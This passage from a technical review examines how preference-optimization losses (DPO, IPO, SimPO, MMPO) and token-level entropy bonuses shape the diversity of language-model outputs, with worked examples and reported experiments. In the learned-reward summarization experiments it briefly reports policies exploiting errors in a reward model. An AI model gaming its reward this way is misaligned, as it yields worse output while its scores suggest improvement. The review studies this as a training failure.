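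They also argue that a low-entropy change concentrates the policy, while a high-entropy change smooths it. For the RLHF target, the change is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the five-answer example, it is spread evenly over A, B and C when their rewards are equal, but falls almost entirely on A when rewards are graded and $\beta = 0.01$. On real instruction-following data, Won and colleagues found mostly high-entropy changes. Low-entropy changes were associated with better results on questions that test knowledge, but these findings are only correlations.

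### What one label per pair does to DPO

DPO's derivation uses the true share of raters who prefer each response, but training uses recorded labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when every label for a pair favors the same response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$.

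Some preferences are unanimous. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the argument to mathematics, where one response in a pair is correct and the other is wrong. Even here, pushing the wrong response's probability toward zero can damage the model's performance more broadly, because the two responses often share many tokens.

In other cases the unanimity comes from having too few labels. Suppose that one rater compares the earlier two answers, which raters prefer 55% and 45% of the time, only once. The winner then has 100% of the recorded preferences, but there is a 45% chance that it is the less popular answer. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-ratio of winner to loser above its reference value. DPO's loss on this pair is $-\ln \sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows and has no minimum. If the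 reference probabilities are equal, bringing the loss down to 0.01 requires a winner-to-loser probability ratio of 99 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{20}$ to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

More labels make false unanimity less likely. For this pair, three raters would all agree 26% of the time and five raters 7% of the time. But in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out that preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair. They add that $\beta$ can slow convergence to the degenerate solution but cannot prevent it.

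Fisch and colleagues also show that the winner need not get all the probability when the loser's falls to zero. If no response appears in more than one pair, every policy that gives the losers zero probability and the winners any positive probability is optimal, so DPO's loss leaves the policy's entropy largely undetermined. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, once each, and choose A and C. A policy that gives A and C 0.1% each and the remaining 99.8% to E, a wrong answer that never appeared in the data, still minimizes the loss.

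Overlapping comparisons can determine which policy direct preference optimization (DPO) learns. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three actions, using three preference labels in which the first action beat the second, the second beat the third, and the first beat the third. At every regularization strength they tried, DPO converged to always choosing the first action. If the third label is reversed, the preferences form a cycle and the optimum is the reference policy.

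Standard RLHF uses the same labels but often avoids the problem, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because its separately trained reward model underfits them. Rewards that a perfect fit would make infinite stay finite, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it. Training too long also carries another risk, according to *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). A policy that has overfitted mislabelled pairs is likely to make strong updates on ambiguous ones, because DPO's updates are largest where the policy ranks a pair worse than the reference policy does.

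### How IPO keeps the gap finite

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO converts preferences into rewards. They define a family of objectives that maximize $\mathbb{E}[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))]$ minus a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function and $y'$ is a comparison response. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% increases $\Psi$ slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

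Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead. A response's reward is then its average chance of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. For a recorded pair, the loss is proportional to

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the same change in log-ratio as before. One label therefore moves the log-ratio by a fixed amount, $1/(2\tau)$, and the loss rises if the policy goes further. If the data contain many labels for the pair and a share $p$ of them favors the first answer, the optimum is $h = (2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

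The table below gives the optimal probability of the preferred answer for the 55% pair, assuming equal reference probabilities. "Many labels" means the labels match the true 55% share.

| Strength ($\beta$ or $\tau$) | DPO, many labels | DPO, one label | IPO, many labels | IPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 51% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 100% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | above 99.99% | 100% | 99.3% | above 99.99% |

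The two coefficients have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. IPO restores the effect of the regularization strength, but it cannot recover the 55% from a single label. At $\tau = 0.1$, its optimum after one label is close to deterministic.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four actions. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) later compared IPO with DPO on language models, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 questions. IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 11.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, on one version of Mistral 7B, and 20.3%, compared with 26.8%, on another. These scores measure the quality of answers, so they do not show whether IPO kept more kinds of answer.

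### SimPO and the effect of response length

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference policy. Its reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens, and its loss also includes a margin $\gamma$ by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \ln \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \ln \pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

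Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Meng and colleagues designed this loss to make the training reward match the quantity that guides generation, rather than deriving it from a reinforcement-learning objective. They had found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

Çağatan and Akgün later supplied a derivation. They start from average reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, whose optimum is $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(y) + \alpha \ln Z$, and after $Z$ cancels, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

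$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha \ln \pi^*(y_1) - \alpha \ln \pi^*(y_2)\big)$$

Like DPO's derivation, this one contains no low-entropy assumption, and at $\alpha = 1$ a 55% preference produces a policy that chooses the preferred response 55% of the time. But Çağatan and Akgün state that the length normalization and the margin do not follow from the derivation and are practical additions.

SimPO normalizes for length because longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalization, the model produced longer and worse text. But normalization also changes the optimum, because equal rewards no longer imply equal probabilities. A 10-token response and a 100-token response that both average a log-probability of −0.1 per token have the same SimPO reward, but their probabilities are 0.37 and 0.00005.

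Dividing by $|y|$ also makes the entropy bonus much weaker than you would expect from $\beta$. For two responses of the same length, it is equivalent to using $\alpha = \beta/|y|$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. With $\beta = 2$ and responses of 100 tokens, $\alpha$ is only 0.02, and a 55% preference makes the favored response about 23,000 times as likely as the other.

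The margin increases this concentration. If 55% of the labels favor one response, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.20 without a margin and 0.37 with $\gamma = 1$, which is in the middle of the recommended range. For the two 100-token responses, the ratio rises from about 23,000 to about 110 million. SimPO also has DPO's problem with single labels, because its logistic loss has no minimum when every label for a pair agrees.

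Real training stops far from these optima. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO models stay close to the reference policy, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed margin also partly substitutes for a reference policy. In their DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model, the reference policy's contribution to the loss stayed within a narrow range, so it acted much like a fixed margin. Their tests of the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning were far less stable.

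### Soft Preference Optimization

Sharifnassab, Ghiassian and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Preference Optimization*, propose a loss whose coefficient sets the entropy of the optimum directly. Their preference term is

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y_w)^\alpha}{\pi(y_w)^\alpha + \pi(y_l)^\alpha}\right]$$

The fraction equals $\sigma(\alpha \ln \pi(y_w) - \alpha \ln \pi(y_l))$, so this loss is the one Çağatan and Akgün's derivation gives before the length normalization and the margin. Sharifnassab and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data cover every pair, the loss's only minimum is the policy proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$.

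Soft Preference Optimization presents this as an advantage over RLHF and DPO, which it describes as inherently tending toward low entropy. The contrast depends partly on which coefficient one lowers, since the optimum of Soft Preference Optimization also becomes deterministic as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The real difference is that this method has two coefficients, so a developer can remove the reference policy entirely and keep $\alpha = 1$, which preserves the raters' proportions. In DPO, weakening the pull of the reference policy also sharpens the response to preferences.

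The second coefficient sets the weight of a separate penalty, usually reverse KL, that covers all the model's outputs instead of only those in the dataset. This penalty also limits the damage from single labels. In the two-answer example with $\alpha = 1$ and a penalty weight of 1, one label gives the winner a probability of 78% instead of 100%. However, estimating the penalty requires responses from the current model, and DPO is simple largely because it doesn't need them.

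### MMPO and the missing entropy term

MMPO, a method based on maximum marginal likelihood, includes a step that explicitly removes entropy from the objective. Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, begin by splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad R(y) = r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

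This is still the RLHF objective, with the same spread-out optimum. They then drop the entropy term $\beta H(\pi)$, which they describe as a simplification. Dropping it preserves the optimum only if entropy barely affects the score, which would be true if all good policies were nearly deterministic. For a policy with a sequence entropy of 10 nats, the missing term at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.0, as large as the difference between a valid and an invalid answer.

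Next, they treat $e^{R(y)}$ as proportional to the probability that a response leads to the desired output, and maximize

$$J_{\mathrm{MML}}(\pi) = \ln \sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{R(y)}$$

The sum is linear in the probabilities, like average reward alone, and taking its logarithm does not change which policy scores highest. The exact objective therefore has a deterministic optimum unless several responses tie for the highest $R$.

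Such ties are rare even with equal rewards, because $R$ also includes the reference probability. In the five-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the values of $R$ are 0.77 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.83 for C and −0.14 for D and E. With Najafi and Fyshe's simplification, the optimal policy always answers B, whereas the original optimum gave A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%.

Training approximates this objective by replacing the sum over all responses with two terms, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response in a fixed dataset. The response with the highest $R$ may not be in the data. The true reward is also unavailable, so the method substitutes constants for the rewards of the two responses, adds the weighted reference log-probabilities, and rescales the results within each batch to between 0 and 1.

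With $s = \ln \pi + R$ for each response, Najafi and Fyshe show that the gradient of the two-term objective is

$$\sigma(s_w - s_l)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y_w) + \sigma(s_l - s_w)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y_l)$$

Both weights are positive and they add up to 1, so each update pushes up both responses, including the rejected one. The preferred response gets the larger push only if $s_w$ is greater than $s_l$. The theorem assumes this, but it can easily be false. If the preferred response starts with a log-probability 20 nats below the rejected one's, the rescaled $R$ can make up at most 1 nat of that gap, so nearly all of the push goes to the rejected response.

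To enforce the right order, Najafi and Fyshe add a DPO-style term, $-\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)$. The complete loss in their published code then simplifies:

$$-\ln\left(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\right) - \ln \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}} = -s_w$$

Since $s_w$ is the preferred response's log-probability plus a term that does not depend on the policy, the gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The rejected response, the reward constants and $\beta$ do not affect it. For each prompt, the optimal policy matches the distribution of preferred responses in the data, which can be diverse if the prompt has several but is deterministic if it has only one.

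Najafi and Fyshe trained four models, with 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 73,000 preference pairs for five epochs, using $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. They compared each trained model with its starting point on AlpacaEval 2, where 50% means no improvement, and measured average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding and reasoning. The table shows the best result for each method, in percent.

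| Model size | Win rate, MMPO | Win rate, DPO | Accuracy, MMPO | Accuracy, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 68.09 | 16.29 | 34.44 | 33.05 |
| 360M | 67.50 | 71.80 | 36.58 | 36.62 |
| 1B | 67.32 | 51.45 | 46.69 | 47.67 |
| 8B | 63.37 | 64.53 | 56.36 | 59.19 |

MMPO's win-rate advantage is clearest at 135M and 1B, where DPO used a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times its rate at 360M and fifty times its rate at 8B. The higher learning rate may partly explain DPO's poor results at those two sizes.

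Najafi and Fyshe also found that MMPO was much less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO and SimPO. This follows algebraically, because $\beta$ has no effect on MMPO's gradient. The finding is therefore not evidence that a regularizer works well across a range of strengths. By the same algebra, removing the rescaling within batches should change nothing, yet they report slightly different results without it. Either the difference is variation between runs, or that experiment used different code from the published listing.

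In another test on the 360M model, they put an approximate entropy term back, and both win rate and accuracy fell. They caution that this does not show that full KL regularization is unnecessary. They report no measure of diversity for any model, so it is unclear whether dropping the entropy term narrowed the range of answers.

### A checklist for a new preference loss

These checks require only the loss, its coefficients and, if available, the code.

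1. Find the objective from which the authors derived the loss, and solve for its optimum with the probabilities as free variables. If they give no objective, solve for the optimum of the loss itself.
2. Look for terms that the derivation drops or approximates. Compare the size of each with the reward gaps between good answers.
3. Fit the loss to a 55% preference between two answers, using the recommended coefficients and a realistic response length. A ratio in the thousands means that the loss treats a slight preference as nearly decisive.
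4. Fit the loss to a single label. If the best gap is infinite, check whether early stopping or a separate penalty limits it.
5. Add up every term in the code and find the gradient for the preferred response and for the rejected one. Then check what the loss implies for responses outside the data.
6. Check whether the experiments drew several responses to each prompt and compared them. A win rate based on one response per prompt says nothing about diversity.

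## Where token-level reinforcement learning assumes few good tokens

Preference losses such as DPO's compare finished responses. Token-level reinforcement learning must also value unfinished ones, because the quality of the next token depends on what can follow it. In soft reinforcement learning, that value combines all the next tokens, while in ordinary reinforcement learning it comes from the best one alone. The two values are nearly equal when a single token dominates, so using the ordinary value in place of the soft one assumes low entropy.

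### The soft value and the maximum

Take an objective that adds an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ to the reward. Let $s$ be the text so far, and let the *action value* $Q(s,a)$ be the future reward and entropy bonus that the optimal policy can expect after appending token $a$. The *soft value* of the text so far is

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

and the optimal policy chooses each token with probability

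$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

*Soft Q(λ)* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms for this setting, contrasts this distribution with the "greedy" policy of ordinary reinforcement learning, which always picks the highest-value action.

Let $M$ be the highest action value and $K$ the number of possible tokens. The sum contains $e^{M/\beta}$ and $K-1$ other positive terms, none of them larger, so it lies between $e^{M/\beta}$ and $K e^{M/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

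$$M \le V(s) \le M + \beta \ln K$$

The soft value is close to $M$ when one token dominates, and it equals $M + \beta \ln K$ when all $K$ tokens tie. If five tokens tie and the rest have far lower values, the soft value exceeds $M$ by about $\beta \ln 5$.

The policy formula also gives the exact gap between $V(s)$ and $M$. For the best token, $V(s) - M = -\beta \ln \pi^*(a_{\text{best}} \mid s)$, which is about $0.01\beta$ if that token has a probability of 99% and about $1.61\beta$ if it has a probability of 20%.

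These gaps add up over a response. Suppose five tokens tie at each of 100 steps, regardless of earlier choices, and $\beta = 0.1$. Using the maximum at every step then understates the value of the prompt by $100 \times 0.1 \times \ln 5$, or about 16 reward units, while a correct answer typically earns 1.

An error that is the same for every next token doesn't affect the policy, because adding a constant to all the action values leaves the probabilities unchanged. The error matters when some tokens leave more good continuations open than others. For example, one opening token might lead to a correct answer with only one possible wording, while another leads to a wrong answer with five tied tokens at each of 100 steps. The first has a value of 1 and the second about 16, so the optimal policy almost always gives the wrong answer. If the maximum replaced the soft value, the policy would prefer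 the correct answer. That behavior is better, but it is optimal for a different objective, and the substitution hides that the original bonus was far too large for responses of this length.

### The soft value under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the soft value by weighting each token with its reference probability:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

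The soft value never exceeds the highest token value, $M$. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Policy Optimization* that it approaches the reference policy's average value when $\beta$ is large and $M$ when $\beta$ is near zero. If the tied best tokens have a combined reference probability of $m$ and all other tokens have far lower values, the soft value is about $M + \beta \ln m$. Five tied tokens that hold 99% of the reference probability therefore cause an error of only about $0.01\beta$. The error depends on the combined reference probability of the best tokens, not on how many there are.

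Moving from whole responses to tokens does not by itself require a low-entropy assumption. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the reward $R$ arrives only at the end, the soft value equals $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta} \mid s]$. The expectation is over continuations from the reference policy, which in that paper is the policy that generated the training samples. Multiplying the optimal token probabilities then gives exactly the response-level target distribution.

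In the earlier example, 90% of continuations are valid after one opening token and 10% after the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft values after these tokens are 0.989 and 0.770, and the optimal policy prefers the first token because of this gap. Using the maximum instead would remove the preference, because the maximum is 1 after both tokens.

### Reading logits as action values

A language model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. At temperature $\beta$, the probability of a token with logit $\ell_a$ is $e^{\ell_a/\beta}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over the vocabulary. The optimal soft policy has the same formula, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of $\ell_a$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal action values. Any language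 model's logits are therefore the optimal soft action values for some reward function.

Under this result, an optimal model can have high or low entropy, depending on the reward function. It can split its probability evenly between two tokens or give the first token 99.995%. The result excludes only probabilities of exactly zero, which would need an infinite logit.

The logits alone also don't determine how promising an unfinished response is. With logits of 2 and 1 at $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are 73% and 27%, and the soft value is 2.31. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the soft value to 7.31. Rafailov and colleagues show that all such shifts correspond to reward functions with the same optimal policy and the same preferences between responses.

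The interpretation does help explain search. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, its most probable response is the one with the highest $r + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so searching for probable text also searches for high regularized reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on 2.8-billion-parameter DPO models that summarized Reddit posts, using beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses in parallel. Five beams improved win rates against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign of over-optimizing an imperfect learned reward.

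### Two bounds with different comparison policies

Entropy bonuses are standard in robotics and games, but their value for language models is disputed. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without them. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025; ICLR 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why they often fail. Its analysis assumes a separate adjustable logit for every token after every possible text, which no real network has.

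The first results concern training without a bonus. Shen proves that the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's sequence entropy, so learning stalls when entropy collapses, whether or not the policy has found good answers. If the gradient has size at most $\varepsilon$, the policy's shortfall from the highest possible reward on a prompt is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{H}\,|\mathcal{D}|}{\pi(y_{\text{best}})}$$

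where $H$ is the maximum response length, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of prompts, and $\pi(y_{\text{best}})$ the current probability of the most probable optimal response.

The proof compares the current policy with a deterministic optimal policy. This is legitimate because, when average reward is the only objective, some deterministic policy is always optimal and all optimal policies earn the same reward. But the resulting bound counts the current policy's probability on only one optimal response per prompt, so it is valid but nearly useless for tasks with many correct answers. For example, with one prompt and 100-token responses, the bound is $20\varepsilon$ for a policy that gives one correct response half the time. It is about $10^{31}\varepsilon$ for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over $2^{100}$ correct responses, although that policy's actual shortfall is zero.

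With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, the bound on the shortfall becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda C} + \lambda H \ln \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}^*|^{1/H}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the number of optimal responses, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the policy. This time the comparison policy is the optimal one that divides its probability evenly among the optimal responses, and it receives an entropy bonus of $\lambda \ln |\mathcal{A}^*|$. No policy can receive more than $\lambda H \ln |\mathcal{A}|$, the bonus for choosing every token uniformly at random. The second term is the difference between these two amounts, which is the *bias* that the bonus introduces.

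For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm in the bias is 11.5 if one token is optimal at each step and 9.2 if ten are. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and 1,000-token responses, the bias is 11.5 or 9.2 reward units, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Making good tokens ten times as common reduces the bias by only a fifth, so vocabulary size and response length contribute much more than the exact number of good tokens.

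A task can have many answers and still be "sparse" in this sense. If $10^{30}$ different 1,000-token responses are optimal, the logarithm is still 11.4.

The bias term is also only an upper bound on the harm. Shen's runs used a bonus of 0.002 with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. At those settings, the formula allows a loss of about 70 reward units if one token is optimal at each step, but the models trained with the bonus did slightly better on average than those without it. The first term is no more informative in practice, because the constant $C$ contains the square of the probability of the least likely token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that square cannot exceed $10^{-10}$, so the improvement from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$ applies only to extremely small gradients.

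Shen also tested sparsity in an artificial one-step task with 100,000 actions. Optimal actions earned 1, another 500 actions earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. An ordinary entropy bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but not when there were five or fewer, probably because the good actions were too hard to find. With one optimal action, Shen's initial settings imply that only about one in 600 batches of 64 samples would include it. Bias in the optimum can't be the cause, because the coefficients were between 0.0005 and 0.0007, at which the formula limits the loss to less than 0.01.

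### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Shen's remedy, AEnt, adds a *clamped* entropy bonus and adjusts its weight during training. At each step, the method discards a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, starting with the least probable tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and computes their entropy. It raises the bonus's weight when this clamped entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when the entropy rises above that range.

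Shen compared AEnt with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus, using three models and six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the six benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
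| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DeepMath | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

AEnt's advantage is consistent but modest. For the two smaller models, Shen reported the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which tends to inflate the results of every method. Shen did not measure how many different solutions the models found.

The theory explains little of this gain. In the language-model runs, the clamp discarded only 25–33% of the vocabulary, which lowers the logarithm in the bias by 0.3 to 0.4 out of about 11.5. In the artificial task, it discarded at least 98%. The adjustable weight doesn't obviously explain the gain either, because a version of AEnt with a constant weight scored similarly, though it wrote longer responses. Shen does not analyze the clamped bonus theoretically.

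In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the role of response length more directly. They argue that an ordinary bonus moves a little probability to unsuitable tokens at every step, and that one such token can ruin a chain of reasoning. If the chance of an unsuitable token is 0.1% per step, 60% of 512-token responses contain none, but only 1.7% of 4,096-token responses do.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different length limits on MATH and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On MATH, mild bonuses helped with a limit of 512 tokens, and every bonus hurt at 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, even the mildest bonus stopped helping somewhere between limits of 32 and 512 tokens. The strongest bonus, with a weight of 0.01, lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64 points at 512, which was nearly all of the baseline's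 accuracy.

Huang and colleagues instead compute the entropy over a much smaller set, either the two most probable tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. With the 99% set, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.3% on MATH and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown, while an ordinary entropy bonus lowered both slightly. They scale up the restricted bonus so that its largest possible value per step matches that of the ordinary bonus, so the improvement suggests that it matters which tokens gain probability.

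A small entropy bonus can also destabilize training, even when the resulting policy scores worse on the objective. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a weight of 0.005 drove a 7-billion-parameter model toward choosing almost uniformly from its whole vocabulary by step 40, while a weight of 0.001 did not. As they write the objective, the bonus is averaged over the tokens of a response, so with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens it is worth at most 0.06. A model that solved even 10% of its training problems would lower its total score by becoming uniform, so the near-uniform policy was a failure of training rather than the objective's optimum. The averaging also matters when comparing papers, because if the code sums the token entropies instead, the same weight is 1,000 times as strong on a 1,000-token response.

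### Entropy bonuses with a learned reward

The experiments so far used programs to check answers. Çağatan and Akgün, whose derivation of SimPO starts from an entropy bonus, also tried such a bonus in RLHF, which uses a learned reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

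For each response, the policy received the reward model's score minus $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln \pi(y)$. The value of $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 across runs. Runs with a KL penalty used the same training procedure, with a penalty weight of 0.05. In the table, "over-optimized" means the policy exploited errors in the reward model, so a higher score no longer meant better summaries.

| Model size | Regularizer | Learning rate | Outcome |
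|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Entropy bonus | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimized at every weight |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | $10^{-7}$ | Stable and better than the starting model, but similar with no bonus |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Over-optimized at every weight, no better than the starting model |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | $10^{-6}$ | Stable and effective |
| 6.9B | Entropy bonus | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimized |
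| 6.9B | Entropy bonus | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |
| 6.9B | KL penalty | $10^{-6}$ | Stable |

The entropy bonus never clearly helped, and training could use a learning rate at least ten times as high with the KL penalty as with the bonus. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that when a policy drifts from its starting point, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus rewards any response that has become improbable, including nonsense. In the 2.8B model, even limiting each update to a tiny change in token probabilities did not prevent over-optimization.

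They then reversed the sign of the bonus to reward low entropy. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1B model now trained stably with weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and its win rate at 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty's. The same change did not fix training for the 2.8B model at any weight they tried. This is weak support for a low-entropy objective, since a method that worked for the 1B model but failed for the 2.8B model gives little reason to think that good summarization policies are nearly deterministic.

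Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance. The judge saw one summary per post, generated by always taking the most probable token, so the win rates could not reflect any benefit from diversity.

The KL penalty succeeded even though it also contains an entropy bonus, the term that MMPO drops. If rewarding entropy were harmful in itself, the KL runs should have done badly too. The failed runs lacked the rest of the penalty, $\beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which discourages implausible text.

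### An objective that keeps every correct answer

Soft Policy Optimization combines an explicit preference for high entropy with a reference policy. Cohen and colleagues want a model that ideally learns all the good responses to a prompt. They give a correct program a reward of 0 and an incorrect one −1, and use a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\ln 100{,}000$, about 0.087. The target distribution then multiplies each incorrect program's weight under the reference policy by $10^{-5}$ and leaves the proportions among correct programs unchanged.

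The method trains the policy directly toward this target. Before training, Cohen and colleagues draw 800 samples per problem from the reference policy to estimate the soft value of the prompt, $V_0$. The loss then pushes the policy toward satisfying

$$V_0 + \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = r(y)$$

for each program $y$. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the equation asks for every correct program to become 10 times as probable and every incorrect one to become 10,000 times less probable. Once a correct program has reached its target, the loss gives no further reason to raise it. Because the equation holds for any program, wherever it came from, training can also use solutions written by people or by other models.

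The estimate of $V_0$ is unreliable on hard problems. If the reference policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 45% chance that all 800 samples fail. The equation then requires each correct program to become 100,000 times as probable, but their combined probability can grow at most 1,000-fold.

Cohen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems. They compared their method, Soft Policy Optimization, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same $\beta$ for both. They report pass@1, the chance that one sampled program passes all the tests, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten does. PPO had the higher pass@1, at 8.4%, against 6.0% for Soft Policy Optimization trained only on its own samples and 6.3% when half the data came from other sources.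 The order was reversed on pass@10, which improved steadily under Soft Policy Optimization but declined somewhat under PPO because PPO soon settled on a single solution per problem.

The two methods have the same optimal policy, so the difference cannot come from the objective. After 100,000 training steps, however, the more diverse policy was less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Which policy is better depends on how many attempts the user can check.

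### Keeping a few tokens or only one

Good tokens appear to be sparse at most steps. Jiang and colleagues found that a few meaningful tokens held the great majority of the probability before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compared bonuses over the top two, five and ten tokens, and the top two gave the best results on all three tasks.

When only a few tokens are good, a calculation can leave out most of the vocabulary. If a short list of tokens has a combined probability $m$ under the optimal policy, computing the soft value from that list alone lowers it by exactly $-\beta \ln m$. With lists that hold 99% of the probability, the total error over 100 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.1 reward units. Keeping only one token when two are tied for best at each step raises the error to 6.9. A derivation can therefore assume that there are few good tokens without assuming that there is only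 one.

Token probabilities can also make a policy look more deterministic than it is. In Huang and colleagues' PPO runs without a bonus, the most probable token had an average probability of about 0.99 on MATH and Countdown, and about 0.88 on a task with a learned reward. They attribute the higher figure to right-or-wrong rewards, which they think push the model onto a single valid path. But the objective doesn't favor a single path, because all correct responses earn the same reward. Even at 0.99, responses can still vary a great deal, though some of the variation may be only in wording. If the most probable token had that probability at each of 1,000 steps, a sampled response would consist entirely of most probable tokens only about four times in 100,000.

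## Checking how many valid answers a task has

A low-entropy assumption does little harm on a task with only one good answer. Anyone judging an objective has to check how many good answers real tasks have, because that number can't be derived algebraically. It depends on when two responses count as different answers, which varies by task.

### Sorting tasks by their valid answers

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight categories by which differences between responses matter to a user. These categories fall into three broader types.

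| Type of task | Examples | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| One checkable answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country; how many divisors 196 has | None, or the method of solution |
| A set of correct solutions | Any Spanish-speaking country; a roll of an imaginary die | Which solution the response gives |
| Open-ended writing, design, explanation and advice | A riddle; a comfortable, low-energy room; a Mother's Day gift | Plot, tone, strategy, perspective or recommendation |

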